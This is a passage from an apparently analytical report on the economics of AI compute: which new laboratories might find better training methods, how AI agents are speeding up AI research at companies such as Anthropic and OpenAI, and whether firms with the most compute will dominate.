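| Reflection AI, Misha Laskin | about $4.6 billion | rented for $150 million a month | Beam 1.0 | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines, Mira Murati | over $2 billion | at least 1 gigawatt, starting in early 2027 | Inkling, Inkling 2 Mini | January 2032 |
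| Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver | $1.1 billion | large cluster on Google's cloud | none | October 2036 |
| AMI Labs, Yann LeCun | about $1 billion | small | no language model | June 2039 |

The dates are very rough. FutureSearch's 80% interval for SSI runs from November 2027 to July 2039, and its page on SSI alone gives June 2030 instead of April 2031.

Silver and LeCun are the most clearly committed to new ideas. Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, compares human data to a fossil fuel and wants systems to learn from their own experience. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doesn't think language models will lead to human-level AI and works on systems that learn to predict how the world behaves. Either laboratory could succeed without the success showing up on a language benchmark, so the late dates partly reflect what FutureSearch chose to measure.

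Thinking Machines has released more, and its first large model, Inkling, was fairly conventional. It has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion for each token. When it came out in July 2026, it was the best open-weight model from an American laboratory, with 41 points on the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the firm's *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). Inkling was still well below the top five. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company also used data generated by other open models, including one from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, in the last phase of training.

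Its second release, Inkling 2 Mini, which came out on 20 November, is more relevant to the bet on ideas. It is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times instead of through more layers. It scores only 20 on the current, harder version of the index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that no model with as few active parameters scores higher. This shows that an unusual design can be efficient in a small model, but it is unknown whether a large model would keep that advantage.

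Reflection AI shows that money and chips aren't enough either. Its first flagship model, Beam 1.0, came out in October and scored 18 points in late November, against 46 or 47 for the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to FutureSearch (2026). At the rental prices used earlier, $150 million a month would buy about 1.4e26 FLOP, more than most of the 2026 Claude models took to train. Reflection may have trained Beam before most of that capacity was available, and it may do better next time, but for now it lacks effective methods rather than compute.

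Looking for new methods would take much less money. Flapping Airplanes, founded by researchers who want models to learn from far less data, raised $180 million in January 2026, according to Low (2026). If it spent all of that on renting chips, it could repeat the published experiments for all 36 of Barnett's methods more than a hundred times, but it could pay for only one or two frontier-sized training runs.

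The record of earlier start-ups is discouraging. S&P Global (2026) found that, of the ten best-funded generative AI start-ups at the beginning of 2024, excluding OpenAI and Anthropic, three had since gone bankrupt, lost their staff to larger companies or otherwise shrunk drastically. Most of the others had raised no more money.

Even if each laboratory has a low chance of success, there can be a reasonable chance that one of them succeeds. If six laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of finding a major new method, the chance that at least one would find it would be 26%. In reality the chances are linked, because several of these laboratories would all benefit if language models stopped improving. The successful laboratory would then need chips for a much larger run, and quickly, before its researchers left or a rival worked out the idea. SSI's deal with Nvidia shows one way to get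 chips without first having a product to sell.

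## What changes when AI systems do the research

Laboratories such as SSI are betting that a few excellent researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. That bet looks worse if AI can do the researchers' work. AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own with tools such as a code editor, already do part of the research at the leading developers. These agents run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, so a company with ten times a rival's compute could run ten times as many experiments and ten times as many agents to design them.

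Good agents could help smaller companies too. A researcher who settles a question with three training runs uses a tenth of the compute of one who needs thirty similar runs. If models learn to choose experiments that well, and anyone can rent them, a small company will be able to answer many more questions with the same chips.

### Good at checkable work, weaker at open questions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved complex code for serving models to users.

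This labour takes a lot of compute. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the rental prices used earlier, $2,400 would rent 67 H100s for a day, but the agents probably use fewer chips because list prices include a profit margin.

People still have to check the agents' results and do the rest of the work, so a 46% success rate doesn't make research 46% faster. Suppose agents finish half of a project instantly and people do the other half at their usual pace. The project then takes half as long, and adding more agents can't shorten it further. Epoch AI has therefore divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current models automate it. The tasks with low ratings may matter more than the average rating.

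Anthropic's figures are most impressive where a computer can check the answer. According to Tom's Hardware, the company regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is one exercise, and Anthropic's real training runs have not become 52 times as fast. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

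Success on tasks like these doesn't show that agents can do research whose results are harder to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of automated research use narrow tasks with verifiable answers, and concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet handle open-ended work.

Models also judge research plans poorly. Anthropic had researchers score model-written proposals for safety research and kept the pairs on which they largely agreed. The best model picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another person and 50% for random guessing.

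### Choosing experiments

The best model has overtaken the experts at a narrower skill, choosing experiments for a problem that someone else has set. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended tasks typical of frontier AI research. The model under test designed each experiment and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent did the programming for every model, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt ended after 40 H100-hours of experiments or 120 hours in total.

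Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, so it needed about 43% as much to reach the same score. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be quite small. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did.

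Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on this test has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores show no similar change in trend. One possible reason is that scores flatten toward the end of a task, so a person would need much more compute to match a slightly better score.

The experiments were also small. At the earlier rates, 40 H100-hours come to about 6e19 FLOP and cost $60. A frontier developer's expensive decisions are about which ideas will still work at 1e25 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much compute. A model that is excellent at choosing $60 experiments could still misjudge which ideas will work at that scale.

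If the result does carry over, discovery will take less compute for everyone. A search that takes 1e24 FLOP would need only 4.3e23. However, a large laboratory will keep the same proportional advantage over a small one, as long as both can rent the same model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether using AI systems to do research speeds up progress comes from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff as it prepared to go public.

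Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models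 or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, progress would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI help, and AI raised it to 1.9 times, a speed-up of roughly 1.6 times. METR also thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, which is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic had just scaled up reinforcement learning.

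Readers can't check the 80%, because most of the key evidence is redacted. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw all of it might still disagree with METR.

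Judging by its reason for the redactions, Anthropic thinks that its rivals don't yet know everything METR saw, and that knowing it would help them.

In August, Anthropic wrote in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

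### Can labour replace experiments?

Agents can supply more ideas, but testing those ideas still takes compute. Economists therefore ask how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly companies change their mix of two inputs when relative prices change. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2.

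If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for scarce compute. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits the result. At 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, assuming the two count equally at the start.

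| Elasticity | Effort with 4 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.3 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their baseline model gave 2.58, the value in the top row of the table. A second model gave −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the bottom row.

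The baseline model measures the compute input in FLOP, while the second model measures it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to frontier size. If the price of a FLOP halves while frontier training runs become ten times as large, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. Over the period of the study, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. In the baseline, they appear to have been buying more of something that had become cheap, whereas in the second model they were paying more for something expensive that they couldn't do without.

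Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, which suggests a very different ratio. The assumption weakens the second model most, because it fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments for the whole decade.

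The baseline estimate also changes with the data and method used. With data from 2020 onward, the elasticity falls to 1.49, with a large margin of error. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They call these results qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes. The second model's estimates stayed close to zero or below it in every check. Whitfill and Wu also point out that adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer if the baseline were right, but the answer changed completely. On balance, their results lean toward complements, though the evidence is weak because it comes from only 27 observations.

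The disagreement depends on how well researchers can predict large runs from small ones. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier size are informative enough, researchers can run a thousand of them with the compute for one frontier run. Whitfill and Wu show that this multiplier does not affect their conclusion if it stays fixed. If AI systems steadily get better at such predictions, each chip will support more useful experiments, and compute will limit progress less, even if labour and experiments are complements. Such predictions are hardest for methods whose benefits depend on scale, because these methods can look useless in small runs.

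Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind this debate is less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments would help most. For example, a company could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare what they achieve.

### When better methods speed up the search for methods

Suppose a company's chips are fixed and AI agents do all its research. A method that doubles efficiency lets twice as many agents run on the same chips, and the larger workforce looks for the next method. But the next method is usually harder to find. The balance between these effects depends on a ratio called r:

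r = growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research inputs

Both kinds of growth are measured in doublings. If research inputs rise fourfold (two doublings) and efficiency rises eightfold (three doublings), r is 1.5.

When agents do the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the research inputs. If r is above 1, that is more than enough to produce the next doubling at the same pace, so progress speeds up without any new chips, but it slows down if r is below 1. The table assumes that twice the effort gets twice as much done in a month, and that the first doubling takes a year.

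| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Whitfill and Wu start from an equation for how fast efficiency improves:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ reflects whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. In these terms, r = λ/(1 − φ).

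The threshold of 1 for r applies only if labour can readily replace experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly 1 and labour makes up half of research effort, r has to exceed 2. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute limits total effort however many agents there are. Progress could then accelerate only if it would also accelerate with a fixed team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

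Nobody knows r well enough to say which row applies. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work that found, on mixed evidence, that r could be above 1. Epoch AI's interval for the yearly gain in efficiency is 2- to 50-fold. If research inputs grew fourfold a year, that would put r anywhere from 0.5 to 2.8. Past efficiency gains came while training runs were growing, so r at fixed compute is probably lower than the historical figures imply. Davidson's downscaling test would measure how much lower.

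Other shortages could matter as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and compute for training, experiments and inference as possible bottlenecks. Agents and experiments compete for the same chips, so a company that runs more agents has less compute left to test their ideas. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model of automated research described earlier leaves out these compute bottlenecks, so its results can't settle whether they matter.

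### Davidson's reading of the METR evidence

Mowshowitz takes METR's findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, AI systems may be less than a year from improving themselves without human help. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but treats whether progress would then keep accelerating as a separate question. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages.

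In the first stage, more capable models supply more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large increase in labour. In the last stage, more research effort produces better models. He has changed his mind only slightly about this stage. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the recent acceleration in progress should change their mind more, because the acceleration still needs an explanation.

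Compute could become a bottleneck in the middle stage, where extra labour has to turn into extra research effort. On the strictest view, progress can't speed up if only labour grows faster. But at Anthropic, progress roughly doubled in speed when labour grew faster but compute did not. Davidson concludes that the strictest view is wrong, though he considers it quite plausible that compute becomes a bottleneck later and thinks the loop's outcome is still uncertain.

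A rough calculation supports his caution. In September OpenAI estimated that its agents did about three days of work for each day a human researcher worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If the same held at Anthropic, total labour, human and AI combined, would have risen fourfold. METR's guess implies that AI sped up progress about 1.6 times. If progress is proportional to research effort, an elasticity of 0.5 in the table fits both numbers. At that elasticity, even a thousandfold increase in labour only doubles research effort, so most of the possible speed-up would already have happened.

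If labour had risen only 2.3-fold, the same speed-up would fit an elasticity of 2.58, with much more speed-up still to come. The calculation combines figures from different companies and relies on a guess about causes and an arbitrary starting balance between labour and compute, so it can't show which elasticity is right. It does show that speed could double even with a bottleneck not far ahead. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, which counts against one being that close, but the main evidence for its finding may be redacted.

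### A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute

Suppose two laboratories start with the same methods, agents do all their research, and labour can readily replace experiments. One has ten times the other's compute, so it also starts with ten times the effective compute. The leader takes a year to double its efficiency for the first time, and the follower starts out improving at a tenth of that speed. The table shows the leader's advantage in effective compute after three years.

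| r | Follower discovers everything itself | Follower learns each method a year late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 times | 13 times |
| 1 | 65 times | 20 times |
| 2 | 570 times | about 120 times |

If r is well above 1, even a follower that copies everything within a year falls far behind, because the leader makes so much progress in that year. If r is 0.5, a follower with good information stays nearly as close to the leader as it was at the start. Secrecy therefore becomes much more valuable as r rises, which would give companies a reason to redact more.

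If experiments are the bottleneck instead, additional agents help the leader little once it has enough to run its experiments. It still runs ten times as many experiments as a follower, but its lead in methods doesn't compound. If the follower chose its experiments 2.3 times as well, the leader's research advantage would fall from 10-fold to 4.3-fold. The follower would need better judgement than the leader, which it won't get from a model that both can rent.

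AI agents are currently better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended research, which suits a small laboratory with excellent researchers. If fifty people at SSI used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, they would spend about $30 million over 250 working days. A company with $8 billion can easily afford that, and the agents would do the work of engineers whom a small laboratory would struggle to hire.

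But it could rent only the models that others release. Anthropic had three unreleased models by November, and its researchers use them without paying a rival's profit margin. If models' skill at choosing experiments keeps doubling every three months, a leader that keeps each new model to itself for three months gets twice as much out of every experiment as a rival that rents the previous one. If the leader also had ten times the compute, it would get twenty times as much out of its research.

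## Why large firms may dominate

Some argue that a few large firms will dominate AI because a firm with ten times a rival's compute can earn enough to keep its lead. Compute produces a better model, the model brings in revenue, and the revenue buys compute for the next model. User data, well-paid researchers and secret methods may then widen the gap.

Outsiders could check little of this until 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares to the public and Epoch AI began estimating how much compute each leading developer uses.

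### One fixed cost, many customers

A developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the model. Suppose a competitive model costs $4 billion to develop and 50 cents per task to run, and customers have 10 billion tasks a year. A single company serving everyone would spend 90 cents per task. If two companies split the market 80 to 20, the larger would spend $1.00 per task and the smaller $2.50.

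Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one supplier can serve it more cheaply than several. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly. They expected more competition in smaller models, which cost less to develop. In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, they described fierce competition among the leading developers but still thought economies of scale could concentrate the market. They also worried that a company that owns the chips or cloud service might favour its own models.

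Research makes up most of the fixed cost that keeps competitors out. A final training run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $105 million, but the leaders spend billions of dollars a year on experiments. A company that can pay for one frontier-sized run is therefore still far from able to compete.

Fixed costs matter less when running the model is expensive. If each task in the example cost $2 to run instead of 50 cents, the smaller company would spend 1.6 times as much per task as the larger one, instead of 2.5 times. The industry may be moving toward spending a larger share on running models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, while research took the larger share the year before.

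### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100 chips. Chen's *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (2026) reports that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment between April and June 2026, 87% more than a year earlier.

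But the owners rent out much of this compute, including to their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company, so ownership figures are a poor guide to who is training the best models. Epoch AI's separate estimates of compute use give a different ranking. SpaceXAI in this table is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

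| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals for the top two overlap so much that either could have been first. Google owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its AI laboratory had to share that compute with cloud customers and with systems such as ad selection.

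Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 16 million were running worldwide at the time, so the five used about 38% of the total. The rest went to smaller language-model developers, to other kinds of AI such as image generation, and to recommendation systems. A new competitor could therefore, in principle, have rented a lot of compute.

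That pool may shrink, because the leaders' budgets are growing faster than the computing power of new chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Because chips are also getting cheaper, the two companies' compute is growing faster than their spending.

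In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the newer figure for chip sales, they would reach 80% in about three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world makes chips.

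### What the next tenfold increase takes

A company that keeps increasing its compute tenfold will eventually need more than anyone has built, and will have to wait for the rest to be built. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long that wait is at each level of investment.

| What has to happen | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
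| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Greatly expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase adds about a year. Chip factories take longest because the specialised machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then need time to install them and reduce the share of defective chips. Some projects take much less time than the table shows. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI puts the usual time for a project of that size at one to two years.

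When Epoch AI drew up the table, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute. Ten times that would be $150 billion, which falls between the level of spending that requires expanding existing chip factories and the level that requires building new ones. At this scale, investors also take longer to learn whether their last investment paid off, so Epoch AI thinks they will increase spending in steps. It estimates that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

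A single training run needs less than all of a company's compute. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 1e27 FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 290,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in the world had the equivalent of 300,000 in June 2025, so the run would have used nearly all of it. A run of 1e28 FLOP over the same period would need 2.9 million, well over the total OpenAI had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving a billion users.

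OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. If OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts, the additional capacity would cost about $380 billion to build.

Long lead times help companies that ordered early. A rival that decides today to build a very large data centre may have to wait until 2028 or 2029. But the same delays also hold back the leader, which gives followers time to improve their methods.

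### The 2022 forecast of a slowdown

Forecasters have expected compute growth to hit limits before. Between 2012 and 2018, the training compute of record-setting models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew almost twelvefold a year. In the January 2022 report *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought this trend could last a few more years at most and might already have begun to slow. They pointed to the cost, the supply of chips and the difficulty of making so many chips work together.

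They were right that growth in training compute had begun to slow. GPT-3 in 2020 used about the same compute as AlphaGo Zero had almost three years before. If training compute had kept growing twelvefold a year after AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, the largest run in July 2025 would have used around 4e31 FLOP and cost about $45 trillion at the earlier rental prices, more than the United States produces in a year.

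Even at this slower rate, training compute grew about 1,600-fold in just over five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or a little over fourfold a year. The obstacles in the CSET report all proved easier to push back than it implied. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025, Colossus had 200,000 chips, used 300 megawatts of power and had hardware that cost about $7 billion. It also found that the hardware cost and power needs of leading systems had both doubled every year since 2019. At that rate, the largest system of early 2030 would cost over $200 billion and need about 10 gigawatts.

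Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend more on better methods. That prediction has held up well, since many of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 1e26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's lead-time analysis may also have been too early in predicting that compute scaling would soon slow. OpenAI's compute stock was growing 2.2-fold a year at the time, and the company then planned to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026. The physical constraints in the table are real, but investors have so far been willing to order further ahead than the analysis assumed.

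The size of the world economy sets a more basic limit on how long this can last. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they could keep increasing their compute fourfold a year only if that spending more than doubled every year. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. A slowdown in compute growth would at first hurt the company with the most compute least, but it would also make competition depend more on methods.

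### Revenue that buys the next model

Anthropic's accounts show how quickly revenue can fund more compute. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and, according to the investment research site Sacra, $9.863 billion between July and September 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue in the same three months was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

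Customers now pay for most of the expansion, unlike a few years ago. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). A laboratory that sells nothing has to raise that money from investors every year.

However, the loop became less efficient in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, but its compute costs rose about 77%, so revenue per dollar of compute spending fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Part of the reason is that Anthropic had not reserved enough capacity in advance. It spent about $5 billion on short-term compute, which the company says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It made an operating loss of $567 million, although this included about $2 billion in charges for an employee donation programme.

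Competition also reduced Anthropic's revenue. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off the quarterly total. A company without close rivals would have less reason to cut prices.

To avoid another shortage, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. This is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Williams (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such commitments. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit to draw on at the end of September. Scale strengthens a leading company while demand grows, but makes it more fragile if demand stalls or customers leave for a better model, because it must still pay for the years of compute it has ordered.

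Even the owners of the data centres are nearing the limit of what they can fund with cash from their operations. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed that cash in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to fund further growth in spending from savings, borrowing or new shares.

### Users, staff and secrets

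The developer of a popular model gets information that rivals lack. When a programmer rejects a suggested change or asks the same question three times, the developer learns where the model fails. If its privacy terms allow, it can then build training tasks around those failures.

Nobody outside the companies has measured how much this helps, but judging by the rankings, it doesn't guarantee success. Meta's apps reach billions of people, but its language models trail. OpenAI serves around a billion users and still lost the lead to Anthropic. The kind of user may matter more than the number, since a professional's long coding task probably teaches a developer more than a million requests for recipes do. Some customers also come through another company's service, and cloud partners accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*.

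Money is an advantage in hiring. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any large public technology company. With that much revenue, a company can pay a researcher several million dollars a year for making its training runs even slightly better.

Researchers began moving into industry long before these salaries. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (*Science*, 2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The study is strong evidence that companies have overtaken universities, but much weaker evidence about which companies will lead, or how many.

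High pay doesn't reliably buy a lead. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous sums to join Meta, but according to Epoch AI, the company was still trying to catch up in May 2026. Researchers also leave and take their experience with them. The founders of Anthropic and of several new laboratories came from OpenAI.

Secrecy only partly protects a company's discoveries. Companies can withhold papers and redact reports, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence, but departing researchers still remember which ideas failed. A secret is most valuable when it takes a long time to find independently and a large training run to exploit. A rival that learns such a secret late may also lack the chips to use it.

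### Anthropic's pitch to investors in 2023

Anthropic once made an especially strong version of this case, telling investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later generations. The claim appeared in fundraising documents that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, in *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*.

It also described the model it wanted to build, which would need about 1e25 FLOP and a billion dollars over 18 months. That plan now looks modest. GPT-4 had already used about twice as much training compute, and Anthropic spends a billion dollars on compute in just over nine days at its third-quarter rate.

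So far, no company has kept the lead. OpenAI had the highest ECI score in August 2025 with GPT-5, Google had it that November with Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic took it in 2026. OpenAI regained it with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic passed OpenAI again in November. OpenAI and Google each had the best model at some point in 2025, but that did not prevent Anthropic from catching up.

The claim was about later generations, though, so the test begins in 2027. It could still prove right if it means that no new company will join the present leading group. Anthropic's proposed mechanism was also reasonable, since AI now does a growing share of AI research. But Anthropic was asking investors for billions of dollars at the time, and the prediction gave them a reason to invest quickly.

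### Does the company with the most compute win?

Anthropic is a counterexample. In December 2025 it had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI, by Epoch AI's median estimates, and its cloud bills for 2024 and 2025 were reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. In November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 set the ECI record.

OpenAI had presented its compute as a decisive advantage. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim argued that Anthropic would probably be hurt by underestimating demand. Anthropic did have to buy expensive short-term compute, but it still took the lead despite the shortage.

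The gap had also narrowed by then. Anthropic's third-quarter spending is equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, compared with the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend in 2026. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, Anthropic would pass OpenAI in roughly a year. Anthropic was never a small competitor, and its success shows only that a company can win with somewhat less compute than its largest rival.

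SpaceXAI and Meta, however, have a great deal of compute and still trail. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Publications* calls the world's largest AI data centre. Yet in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Those chips were apparently worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceXAI, which had built a data centre for its own models. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but used perhaps half of it to rank posts and advertisements.

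Across all five developers, however, compute predicts success to some extent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used the most at the end of 2025, and those three have traded the lead since GPT-5. Five companies are too few to show a reliable pattern, and success also increases compute, because a company with a successful model earns money to rent more chips. The figures fit a threshold better than a steady advantage from each extra chip. No company with less than roughly a million H100 equivalents held the lead in this period, but above that level, methods and management seem to have decided the order.

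### Can a newcomer rent its way in?

A newcomer doesn't need years of revenue first if outside investors will pay for its compute. Anthropic's expansion is the best test of this. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders have since committed to the project.

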